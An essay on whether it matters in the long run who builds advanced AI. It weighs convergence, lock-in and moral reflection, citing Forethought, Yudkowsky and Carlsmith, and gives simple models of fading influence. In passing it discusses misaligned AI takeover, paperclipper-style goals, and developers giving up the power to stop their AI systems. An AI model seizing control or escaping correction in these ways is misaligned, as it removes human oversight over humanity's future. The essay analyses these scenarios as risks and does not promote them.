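# Does it matter in the long run who builds advanced AI? Arguments for convergence and for lock-in

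## What does it mean to say that it does not matter who builds advanced AI?

Advanced AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do essentially all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build it, and much of the public argument about that race rests on the assumption that it matters who wins. A smaller group of writers, mostly philosophers and researchers interested in the very long run, asks whether who wins would still make a difference after thousands or millions of years. Some of these writers think that reflection, competition or the AI systems' own values would erase the differences between one winner and another. Others think that advanced AI would let the winner's values last indefinitely, in which case few things could matter more than who wins.

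Suppose two rival developers are both close to building advanced AI. One wants people to be free to live as they please, and the other wants a world that honours a particular religion. Whichever succeeds becomes the controller, meaning the person, company, state or AI system whose decisions direct the most powerful AI systems. The next few decades would presumably look very different depending on which developer succeeded. But life on Earth could go on for millions of years, and life in space perhaps for trillions, so nearly all of the future would come long after those decades. What would have to happen for it not to matter, in a million years, who the controller was?

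### Five views of the far future

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman list five possible answers to the broader question of what will become of intelligent life. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) The list sorts the possibilities well, although they did not draw it up with rival developers in mind.

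| View | What happens | Does the first controller matter in the long run? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years | No, since nobody's project survives |
| Darwinian selection | Life spreads through the stars and evolves rapidly toward maximal reproductive fitness | No, since selection strips out values that cost offspring |
| Moral reflection | Thinking about morality reliably leads intelligent life to one "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures | No, since either developer's successors end up with that goal |
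| Permanent unpredictability | At no point can anyone predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following 1,000 years | Possibly, but nobody can say how |
| Contingent stability | Many features of society can last for millions or trillions of years, and they can take many different shapes | Yes, if the controller's identity helps to settle the shape |

In the extinction row, who controls AI is irrelevant only if extinction would happen whoever wins. If one developer is more careful than the other, and so less likely to get everyone killed, survival depends on which one wins. The same goes for misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals nobody intended gain control over humanity's future. If that happened under either developer, the developers' own values might not matter, but their competence still would.

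Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend contingent stability by arguing that advanced AI would make it technologically feasible to build very long-lived institutions with a wide variety of goals. They say little about how likely anyone is to build them. They find permanent unpredictability unlikely, but grant that one could reasonably argue that extinction, selection or reflection is the probable long-run outcome. They also allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal they could not later change, and that most humans might come to fairly similar ideas about what is good after enough thought. So a reader could accept every engineering claim in the paper and still expect the two developers' worlds to end up alike.

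### Convergence, path dependence and lock-in

A convergence argument is an argument that different initial controllers would lead to the same, or equally valuable, long-run outcomes. Under path dependence, by contrast, later outcomes depend on which of several possible early events happened. A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom. A marble dropped on a hilly landscape also settles, but which valley it ends up in depends on where it started and which way it first rolled.

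In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives three conditions that an early event must meet to matter in the very long run. Its effect must be one that could easily not have happened, it must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it must change what we should expect the future to be worth, even the very distant future. A corrosion-proof box buried deep underground might meet the first two conditions, but it would not matter because it would fail the third.

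The term "lock-in" causes the most trouble. In ordinary use it suggests a trap, and several authors define it roughly that way. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Weak point in most important century* uses it for key facts about society, such as who is in power or which ideology dominates, staying in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) reserves it for cases where key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject Ord's version because it doesn't specify for whom change is impossible. AI systems built to dislike a certain change, for example, would never make it, even though nothing would stop them. MacAskill has the same worry about rulers who keep the world as it is for as long as they live. They could change their minds at any time, yet this is one of the central cases the word should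 cover.

Finnveden and his co-authors therefore define lock-in by uncertainty. A feature of the long-run future locks in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial chance afterwards. Human extinction would be an example, as would a wave of space settlement in many directions at once if it made global coordination permanently infeasible. In the type most relevant to rival developers, which the paper calls global value lock-in, all powerful actors end up with values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

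Under this definition, the world can keep changing after lock-in. In MacAskill's example, either the United States or China becomes the hegemon, a single power with uncontested control over the world. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, and the outcome of the contest might still shape everything that came later. The definition can also count both a tyrant who freezes his current prejudices and a society that has thought for ten thousand years and is unlikely to change its mind as cases of lock-in, which its authors concede is a drawback. Lock-in therefore does not necessarily mean that something has gone wrong.

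Lock-in does not by itself show that it mattered who was in control. If both developers would have locked in the same values, the choice between them made no difference. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) has terms for this, which Jakob (2022) explains in *Visualizations of the significance*. The significance of a state of affairs is the average value it adds while it lasts, its persistence is how long it lasts, and its contingency depends on how much of that time the world would have spent in the same state anyway. If a controller permanently abolished some cruelty that its rival would also have abolished, the change would score highly on significance and persistence but zero on contingency.

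### Three things the claim can mean

People who say that it does not matter who builds advanced AI may be making quite different claims, and an argument for one can have no bearing on the others.

The boldest version of the claim is that the outcomes are the same. The two developers' worlds may differ in details, such as the languages their inhabitants speak, but they match in everything that anyone would care about. The arguments from Darwinian selection and from moral reflection both support this version. It is demanding, because one important and lasting difference would refute it.

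Someone could instead say that the outcomes differ but are about equally valuable. The libertarian's world and the religious world would remain distinct forever, with neither much better than the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, examine the "easy eutopia" view, which would make this plausible. On that view, a wide range of futures would be near-best, even if nobody aimed carefully at anything in particular. They define a near-best future as one that achieves at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mostly-great future achieves at least 50%. Their test case is a world of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that harms no one, with war gone, nature restored and very little suffering among animals or digital beings. If that world is about as good as things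 get, then any controller who delivers plenty and leaves people alone does about as well as any other.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it. By their definition, a future is worth less than half of the best if a coin-flip between the best and near-term extinction would be preferable to having that future for certain. On this measure, the pleasant world above might still lose most of its value through one mistake, such as treating digital minds as property, staying tiny when it could have filled a galaxy with flourishing lives, or relying on a false theory of what makes a life go well. They suggest treating the value of a future as a product of many such factors. With ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1, a world that scores 0.9 on every one is worth 35% of the best. If one score drops to 0.1, it is worth 4%. The argument depends on which moral view is used to score the factors. *How hard to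 achieve is eutopia?*, a shorter treatment of the question, calls views on which many futures come close to the best "easygoing" and views on which few do "fussy". Moorhouse and MacAskill find it surprisingly difficult to construct a plausible easygoing view.

But fussiness does not automatically make the choice of controller important. If the target is very narrow and neither developer is aiming at it, one world might achieve 1% of the possible value and the other 2%. That gap could be enormous in absolute terms, but it is small next to the 98% that both would miss. A pessimist about both developers might reasonably say that most of the possible value does not depend on which of them wins the race.

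The remaining claim is that the outcomes differ in value, but in ways nobody can foresee, so the two developers look equal to us now. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* distinguishes two challenges to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. The control challenge is that we have no power to improve the far future substantially, however well informed we might be. The epistemic challenge is that some actions might improve it, but we cannot tell them apart from actions that would do nothing or do harm. Tarsney finds the epistemic challenge much more plausible. A person who knew the objective chances of every consequence could write a book of precise instructions for key people and institutions, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it. It is hard to believe that such a person could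 find no way to make a lasting difference, so if we cannot make one, it is because we lack knowledge.

The two challenges lead to much the same decision if someone must decide today, but they have different implications for further study. If the controller's identity has no lasting effect, learning more about the two developers won't help us improve the far future. If it has a lasting effect but we don't know which developer would be better, further study might be very valuable, though it is hard to say whether we can ever learn enough to rank the leaders.

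People also tend to apply this agnosticism selectively. Many who decline to say whether an American or a Chinese hegemon would be better in the long run are sure that a misaligned takeover would be worse than either. MacAskill points out that a takeover would probably not leave the universe empty, because the AI systems would go on to build a civilisation of their own. Calling that outcome bad therefore means comparing one civilisation with another, which the agnostic said could not be done. MacAskill considers the reply that human-run futures resemble one another far more than any of them resembles an AI-run future, and he answers that human-run futures probably vary dramatically in value too. The reply seems stronger than he allows, since we may be able to foresee a large difference in value even when we cannot foresee a small one. But anyone who makes it has given up the claim that nothing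 about the far future can be foreseen, and is now arguing about how much these futures differ.

### Convergence on what?

Convergence arguments should not be reassuring by themselves. The Darwinian view, for example, is a convergence argument on which every controller's project eventually gives way to the same competition to reproduce. If a worse developer wins, this does no lasting harm, but only because a better developer would have done no lasting good.

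It is reassuring that different builders would end up in the same place only if that place is a good one. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term WAM-convergence (widespread, accurate and motivational) for a future in which most powerful actors reach the correct moral view and are moved to act on it. If we should expect this under reasonably good conditions, then even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly-great future, and a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this. But people can also come to agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Polygamy was a defining feature of the Mormon Church until the late nineteenth century, when the United States government put the Church under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove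 of the practice. Whether or not polygamy is wrong, similar pressure would have worked as well to make a Church that opposed it accept it.

So "the controller does not matter" can be very good or very bad news. Someone who expects the common outcome to be bad has a reason to hope for path dependence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that humane values and institutions such as liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run.

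### A simple model of fading influence

A small calculation makes the disagreement more precise. Let there be two value regimes, A and B, one for each developer. In each century, A gives way to B with probability p, and B gives way to A with probability q. Write a(t) for the chance that A rules after t centuries if A's developer won the race. To be ruling in the next century, A must either rule now and survive, or be out of power now and return:

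a(t+1) = (1 − p) × a(t) + q × (1 − a(t)) = q + (1 − p − q) × a(t)

The same rule holds for b(t), the chance that A rules after t centuries if B's developer won. Subtract one from the other and the q on its own cancels. The gap between the two chances starts at 1 and shrinks by the factor (1 − p − q) every century, so after t centuries it is

gap(t) = (1 − p − q)^t

The race's expected effect on how good the world is at that date equals the gap multiplied by the difference in value between the two regimes. If p or q is appreciable, the gap shrinks toward zero over time and the outcomes become the same. If the regimes are equally good, the difference in value is zero, so the race has no expected effect. If we cannot tell which regime is better, we do not know whether the effect is positive or negative.

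Suppose p = q = 1% per century. These rates are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them, but they assume a lot of stability: a regime would last 10,000 years on average, longer than any state has lasted. Even so, only about 13% of the initial gap remains after 10,000 years, about two billionths after 100,000 years, and effectively none after a million. In the long run, each regime is in power half the time, regardless of who won the race.

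The formula expresses in numbers the objection that effects "wash out". Tarsney's own model is similar. It includes what he calls exogenous nullifying events, after which the state in which the world began no longer matters. The formula can be read the same way. Each century carries a chance of p + q that some upheaval settles the regime afresh, regardless of who held power before, and the gap is the chance that no such upheaval has happened yet. History offers many possible causes, including invasion, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, the death of a ruler, revolt and new technology.

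Who builds advanced AI could make almost no difference a million years from now and still matter a great deal before then. With the same 1% rates, the winner's regime would hold power for about 5,000 more years on average, added up over all time, than if it had lost. That is half a per cent of a million years, but about as long as recorded history.

In this model, lock-in means that the switching probabilities fall towards zero. With p and q at one in a million per century, 98% of the gap remains after a million years, but only about two billionths of it remains after a billion. The forum post *Until the stars burn out* similarly argues that a lock-in with some chance of ending in every period may shape much less of the future than the word suggests, unless that chance is so low that the lock-in is likely to outlast the habitable universe.

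For the winner to matter in the long run, both the probability that A gives way to B and the probability that B gives way to A have to fall. Suppose that A becomes perfectly stable, so that p = 0, while B still has a 1% chance per century of giving way to A. Then the world ends up permanently under A whoever wins, though somewhat later if A's developer loses. One regime has locked in completely, and the result is convergence. Tarsney calls the two requirements persistence and complement persistence. Believers in moral reflection can be understood as holding that the correct values are like A, in that other values eventually lead to them and nobody who reaches them leaves.

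The timing of a fall in the rates matters, as well as its size. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi answer the wash-out objection by arguing that values, institutions and the distribution of resources might lock in during this century. Lock-in could also come later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if there is a fixed chance every year of entering a stable state, a society will eventually enter one. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably and then stops with the ball in a single slot. If the model keeps p and q at 1% per century and adds a 1% chance per century that the regime then in power becomes permanent, about a third of the initial gap lasts forever. If that added chance is 10%, the permanent share is about 85%. With p and q unchanged, the fate of the two developers' values depends on whether lock-in comes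 before or after the first upheaval.

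## Would reflection aided by AI lead different controllers to the same values?

Reflection means thinking through one's values with more time, information and argument, possibly with AI help, and revising them. Some people don't much mind who builds advanced AI because they expect the winner to reflect a great deal. In the earlier example of the libertarian and religious developers, whoever wins will be able to consult AI advisers that know more and reason better than any philosopher. These people hope that after enough reflection, both developers would want the same world.

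The argument has four steps.

1. Much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes or bad reasoning.
2. Advanced AI would correct those mistakes.
3. Once the mistakes are gone, people's idealised values, the ones they would hold after reflection under good conditions, turn out to be the same or nearly so.
4. Controllers would act on their idealised values.

The first two steps are fairly easy to believe. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it. Much of the religious developer's programme would lose its point if he stopped believing that God exists and wants certain things. On the second step, the philosopher Nick Bostrom speculates in *Superintelligence* that philosophy has moved slowly because human brains are bad at it. He compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. MacAskill and Moorhouse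 quote him in their essay for Forethought and mostly agree. They expect AI to reason about ethics better than any human can, and they expect each person to be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years.

They disagree with the optimists about steps 3 and 4. An adviser can correct all of a person's factual errors without changing what that person cares about.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

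The best-known plan that relies on idealised values is more than twenty years old. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what a developer should tell a superintelligent AI to do, supposing that the developer had already solved the harder problem of making an AI keep to any goal at all. (Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew better his "volition", and he extends the idea to all of humankind's choices. The AI would work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together. It would then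 act where those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with the extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with someone who would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. He wanted the AI to require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our remote future selves had an 80% chance of placing huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we could not follow. That would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes now, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them.

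One of his stated aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting instructions. He imagines that the programmers closest to success belong to al-Qaeda, but are unusually careful and fear that their own mistakes might ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew in their position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, since he would refuse. They would do better to tell him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself rather than trust his present self, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. To be consistent, they must then follow the same advice.

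If this procedure worked, the winner's identity would not matter, even if the two developers' own values never converged. The procedure takes everybody's wishes as input, so its output should be much the same whoever runs it. But the winner has to choose to run it, so it still matters whether the winner is someone like Yudkowsky's "Dennis", who thinks that he ought to own the world outright. Setting aside people like Dennis and developers who never worry that they might be wrong, Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the remaining projects would have anything left to fight over.

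The truce also depends on nobody knowing the result. The programmers in the story agree to include all of humanity because they expect humanity, once wiser, to accept Islam. Yudkowsky remarks that he would not want them to discover that everyone will end up an atheist. That discovery would give them a motive to fight back.

Yudkowsky was not confident that human wishes would cohere when extrapolated. He thought it quite unlikely that there was a single unifying moral theory for everyone to find. Different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different end states, each best by its own standard. He also took seriously the possibility that 80% of humanity, fully extrapolated, would be selfish and would vote to disenfranchise the kinder 20%. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*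 lists possible non-convergence as one of the plan's two main problems, along with the difficulty of building it. Yudkowsky called his essay on the plan obsolete two days after writing it, because he had confused a procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a world he would like to live in.

### The reflective dictator

A dictator would consult only himself. People who expect WAM-convergence, as many readers of MacAskill and Moorhouse's drafts did, think this might well be enough. Nobody else's views would have to converge, but the dictator would have to get morality right and care about acting on it.

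Controllers must care about doing good in a particular way. Suppose Alice spends her time helping the poor and thinks this is the best thing she could do. If she learned that something else was better, she might carry on anyway, or she might switch because she is trying to do whatever is best. Philosophers say that in the second case she is motivated by the good *de dicto*, under that description, and some of them find this attitude rather fetishistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a very good future may need people who are motivated this way. If only a narrow range of futures would be very good, it would be a strange coincidence for a ruler to bring one about while aiming at something else.

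They also restrict the claim to "reasonably good conditions", meaning that nothing prevents people from producing a very good future if they want to. Extinction would prevent it, and so would a lock-in that came before people had finished reflecting. Competition might determine the outcome regardless of what anyone chooses. Some false ideas might be so persuasive that merely considering them converts people permanently. Anyone who expects a dictator to reach good values through reflection must therefore also expect him to have time to reflect and to keep his judgement intact.

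### Agreement that runs out

One reason to expect convergence is that people already agree about a lot. Nearly everyone is in favour of health, wealth and the freedom to run one's own life. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that these are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them tells us little about whether people share the same purposes. For example, hedonists believe a good life consists of pleasant experience, while others believe it consists of getting what one wants. Both groups would favour curing diseases. But a technology that could optimise a life for pleasure alone might produce something close to undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left, which the second group would consider a poor life.

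They imagine two people with different moral views, each listing improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists begin with curing the easy diseases and ending extreme poverty. Further down, perhaps very far from where we are now, the lists differ, and from that point a future that is near-best by one list can't be near-best by the other.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, quotes a similar thought from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share several stops, then one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. But Alexander suggests that if each pursued their system to its limit, the utilitarian would fill the universe with drugged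 rats and the believer would sing hymns for ever inside giant jewelled cubes. The examples are jokes, but it is plausible that moral systems agree about ordinary cases partly because people devised them to fit those cases.

Past moral progress is the other common reason for optimism. Slavery is now illegal, women can vote, and even dictatorships present themselves as democracies. If education and wisdom drove these changes, more of both might bring more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this because we are ourselves products of the process we are judging. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's image of friends standing along a beach at sunset, who each see the line of light on the water pointing straight at them. Similarly, history might look like moral progress to us because it led to the values we hold.

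They also offer explanations of the trend that give no reason to expect it to continue. It may have been one large wave that could have gone another way, for example if China had industrialised first. It may suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case it could end when human labour loses its value. Even if the progress is real, much of it came about because mistreated people protested, went on strike and made their case, which the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day cannot do. Developers could also design digital minds to enjoy servitude and never complain about it. If so, protest by the victims, which drove much of the past century's progress, would not correct some of the mistakes that matter most.

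None of this shows that values will diverge. It removes two pieces of evidence that they won't.

### Will longer reflection bring people together?

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that nobody has done much reflecting yet, so values that are close now could still diverge with more reflection. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are near each other after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

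In a footnote to the version of the essay with its notes, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Forethought's authors model this as Brownian motion, the mathematician's version of aimless wandering. Each person's moral view is a point on a plane. All the points start together, and each then moves at random, independently of the rest. If σ measures how fast views wander, the expected gap between two people after a time t is

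gap(t) = σ × √(π × t)

A hundred times as much reflection therefore leaves two people ten times as far apart. The gap never stops growing.

But the model assumes that the walkers have no destination, and whether they have one is what the dispute is about. Suppose that something draws every view back towards a single point, and draws harder the further away a view has strayed. Let k be the strength of the pull. The expected gap then widens for a while and levels off at

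σ × √(π ÷ 2k)

If k is large, people end up close together, however long they walk. If k is zero, the first formula applies. There could also be several such points, with each person heading for the nearest. More reflection would then reliably lead people to different places, which is the case Yudkowsky worried about. We can't learn from the analogy which of these descriptions fits moral thought, but it does explain why the convergence we see today, after so little walking, fits all of them.

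Some features of a world with advanced AI would make values drift faster. People may alter their own minds, with some remaining more or less human and others becoming something else. They may also take advice from AI systems trained in different ways by different companies. Rival controllers would presumably consult their own companies' systems, so they might not hear the same arguments.

### People who would rather not

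Even if reflection would lead every controller to the same values, a controller might choose not to reflect fully. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, then ask how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. A controller could use an AI the same way, letting it question everything except the controller's religion, the nation or the interests of biological humans.

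Others might let the AI question everything and then ignore its conclusions. Suppose you are buying a birthday present for your partner. You suspect that after countless years of honest ethical thought you would no longer see why your partner's interests should count for more than a stranger's, and would spend the money differently. Most people would still buy the present. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most people today would find the idea of deferring to an idealised self confusing, assume that reflection would not change their views, or regard the reflective self as an unwelcome stranger. The reflective self could try to explain its reasoning, but an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of study may not persuade them today, just as a Sumerian priest of 2500 BC would not have seen the importance of online privacy.

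In a 2021 essay on idealised values, to which MacAskill and Moorhouse refer readers, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" presents his ideal world, an immense arrangement of light bouncing between tiny machines. He concedes that it probably isn't conscious, and he cannot explain its appeal. Present-day Joe could choose a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him gravely that this would be a terrible mistake. The example leaves open whether galaxy Joe sees something precious or his values have gone wrong.

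If there are facts about value, they settle which of a person's possible idealised selves is right. Carlsmith considers the case where there are no such facts and what is valuable for a person is whatever their idealised self would value. Then it matters a great deal how the person is idealised, and nothing outside the person settles the choice. In one of his examples, a novel reliably turns its readers into egoists without making them believe anything false. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether reading it would be part of his reflection or would be brainwashing. After reading it he would approve of having done so, but that doesn't help him decide beforehand. Carlsmith concludes that a hypothetical self's verdict has authority over people only if they choose to give it that authority.

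A controller deciding how much reflection to permit, with the future of the world at stake, faces an awkward trade-off. He would readily accept the results of a short reflection, but it would probably preserve most of the differences between him and his rivals. Reflection long enough to remove those differences may produce a result that he finds alien. Optimists about convergence need him to permit the longer reflection and accept its result anyway.

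### With moral facts and without them

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against WAM-convergence is that it faces a problem whether moral realism or antirealism is true, though the problem is different in each case. Realists think that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and antirealists think that there are not.

If moral realism is true, there are at least moral facts for different controllers to converge on. But if those facts don't depend on our preferences, there is no reason to expect them to match our preferences, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the correct moral view would probably strike most people as weird. Whether people would seek out that view and act on it depends on how moral belief relates to motivation. According to internalism, anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong is to some degree motivated not to do it. In that case, people may avoid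 learning what is right, much as they avoid lectures on how much they ought to give to charity. According to externalism, people can believe an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. The whole world might then accept the moral truth without changing its behavior, like people who agree that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

This half of the dilemma seems inconclusive to me, because a controller could commit himself before he knows the answer.

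A developer might instruct his AI systems to discover what is best and do it, whatever it turns out to be, and then give up the power to stop them. After that, it wouldn't matter if he recoiled from their conclusions, as internalists might expect, or was indifferent to them, as externalists allow. Few people would give such an order, though, and it would be disastrous if the AI had bad moral judgement. Because developers may differ in whether they would give it, it could matter a great deal who wins, even if moral realism is true and an AI could find the moral truth.

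Antirealism ties morality to motivation, but it removes the objective moral truth that people might have converged on. On the simplest version, "better" just means "preferred by me". People prefer different things, starting with their own survival over other people's, so no future can satisfy everyone's present preferences. On a more sophisticated version, "better" means "what I would prefer after idealisation". People might then still converge if there were one objectively correct way to idealise. But someone who became an antirealist because they doubted objective moral standards has little reason to accept an objective standard for reflection.

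If each person reflects in the way they favour, MacAskill and Moorhouse think too much is left open for everyone to reach the same values. They consider the most favourable case, in which two people have both arrived at classical utilitarianism and want as much happiness as possible. The two still have to agree on what happiness is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. There may be a vast range of possible experiences that nobody has ever had. If there are no moral facts, none of these experiences is the correct choice, and shared human tastes are too imprecise to lead both people to the same one. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that most experiences are far less valuable than the best ones that the same resources could produce. Even a small difference between the two utilitarians' choices could therefore mean that each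 sees the other's future as missing most of its potential value.

Non-utilitarians have more to disagree about than utilitarians do, such as how to weigh happiness against knowledge or beauty. People can also differ in how they reflect, so when an intuition conflicts with a simpler theory, one person may give up the intuition while another gives up the theory.

Some readers of the drafts objected that, after reflection, they would still expect to want other people to get what those people want, especially people who resemble them. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that both parties will have changed beyond recognition by then, and compare this expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that she and her classmate will be best friends forever. Another argument for convergence is that everyone is drawn to some experiences and repelled by others, which gives even antirealists something to converge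 on. But many people value unpleasant experiences, such as hard exercise or sad films, so what we value is not the same as what attracts us.

### Would abundance make controllers generous?

Another argument for optimism works even if no one changes their mind. People who control an automated economy might be millions or billions of times richer than we are. Spending more on themselves would soon bring them little, since a second house adds less than the first, but the thousandth life saved is worth as much as the first. So a very rich person with even a faint wish to do good should end up spending nearly everything on it.

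Forethought's authors express this with a utility function in which x is spending on oneself and y is spending on others:

U(x, y) = f(x) + y

Here f rises more slowly as x grows. The person spends on themselves until another dollar spent that way would add less value than a dollar given away, and gives away the rest. For example, suppose f(x) is $10 million times the natural logarithm of x. Self-interested spending then stops at $10 million, so someone with $20 million gives away half, someone with $1 billion gives away 99%, and someone with $1 trillion gives away 99.999%.

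MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that most of a vast fortune will be spent on the wants that take the most to satisfy, but they deny that those wants must be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to collect galaxies as other people collect stamps, or want ever more shrines to himself. Some wants are competitive, like the wish for a larger work of galactic art than a rival has. Others are ideological, and the person who holds them may never have examined them.

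The formula shows how much depends on this. Add a term for shrines, z, which the person values at c times as much per dollar as helping others:

U(x, y, z) = f(x) + y + c × z

A controller builds no shrines if c is 0.99, but spends every dollar beyond the first $10 million or so on them if c is 1.01. Real people's preferences don't switch so sharply, but two controllers who behave almost identically with a few million dollars could still do opposite things with a galaxy, so abundance might magnify small differences between controllers.

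MacAskill and Moorhouse cite billionaires' giving as evidence. Billionaires' total wealth is about $16 trillion, which at a real return of 5% yields $800 billion a year without reducing the principal. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. The $50 billion is an estimate based on the giving of people with more than $30 million, who gave about $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold roughly a quarter of that group's wealth, and the estimate assumes that they also account for a quarter of its giving.

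The 6% is less damning than it looks. Billionaires reinvest most of what they earn, and MacAskill and Moorhouse guess in a note that giving makes up perhaps 20% to 50% of what they actually spend. An altruist who means to give later would also look stingy in any one year. On the other hand, they find very little correlation today between how rich people are and what share they give, which is hard to square with the idea that wealth by itself brings generosity. They call the evidence weak, which seems right, since nobody has yet been rich enough to test the claim at the scale that matters. (Patient altruists might also come to own more of the world by saving more than everyone else, but that would be a result of competition and not of reflection.)

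### If AIs would diverge, why wouldn't people?

Many people who trust human reflection are very worried about AI systems with the wrong goals. Carlsmith asks whether these two views are consistent. The standard example of an AI with the wrong goals is the "paperclipper", which turns everything within reach into paperclips. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a powerful enough AI pursuing something only slightly different would produce a future worth almost nothing. The reasoning is that two goals that lead to similar outcomes in ordinary circumstances lead to different ones when one of them is pursued to an extreme.

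The same reasoning applies between humans. If slightly different values are worthless to each other when pursued to the extreme, Carlsmith wonders what protects one human from another. Human impulses are also inconsistent, and people could reconcile them in many ways. On reflection, utilitarians might split into factions devoted to "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2", slightly different recipes for perfect pleasure, and each would regard the other's universe as wasted. People also care a great deal about themselves and their families, and Bob's wish for his own flourishing doesn't converge with Sally's wish for hers. People could be similar enough for their values to converge anyway, but Carlsmith calls that a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

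He does not conclude that everyone else is a paperclipper. He thinks a great many humans would create something far better than paperclips if they had the power, and he suspects that some of the assumptions about extreme optimisation are wrong. If they are wrong about humans, they may also be less accurate about AIs than people suppose.

A commenter quoted alongside the LessWrong post *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* raises a different objection. If other people's values do not overlap with ours, and powerful agents with different values are always bad for us, then population growth must be bad for us too. But it doesn't seem to be, since few of us would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. This is a fair point about a world in which many people share power, trade and need each other, but it is weaker when applied to a single controller who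 needs nobody.

### What would have to be true for convergence

The best case for convergence has to identify something in the world, beyond human nature, that would lead different minds to the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest two possibilities. The arguments for the correct moral view might be so much better than the arguments for any other that any careful thinker would come to accept them. Or the value of an experience might be obvious to whoever has it. It is hard to imagine being in agony without thinking that one is in pain, and it may be equally hard to enjoy the best experiences without seeing that they are good. If so, a controller who tried enough of them would learn what was worth promoting.

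Because either would work on AIs and aliens as well as on people, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt the popular middle position that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs. They think it more likely that nearly everyone converges or that nearly no one does. If nearly everyone does, a misaligned AI might eventually reach the same values as a human controller. If nearly no one does, even a well-meaning human rival might not.

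Whether shared human nature would lead different controllers to a very good future depends on the standard for "very good". Two human controllers who would never agree on the ideal experience might still both abolish torture, famine and early death. Yudkowsky's rule that people need less agreement to avoid a bad outcome than to reach a good one supports this. Shared human nature may be enough for a future free of horrors and full of people living well, but it probably isn't enough for one close to the best possible.

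Moorhouse has since softened the claim a little. Answering readers' questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he listed several optimistic positions that he considers "not totally doomed". One is to want whatever is truly valuable and trust that the processes guiding the future will find it. Another is to want what one would want after idealised reflection and expect the future to imitate that reflection closely enough. A reader in the thread asked why, if humanity will probably miss the island, as the essay argues, we shouldn't work on the ship instead and make society better at drifting into good waters. On that view, a controller's final values matter less than whether he would leave people able to notice and correct mistakes.

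The arguments for convergence have made MacAskill somewhat more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments in the essay, then settled on 5% to 10% after studying them. But he and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining between people who still disagree than about everyone coming to agree.

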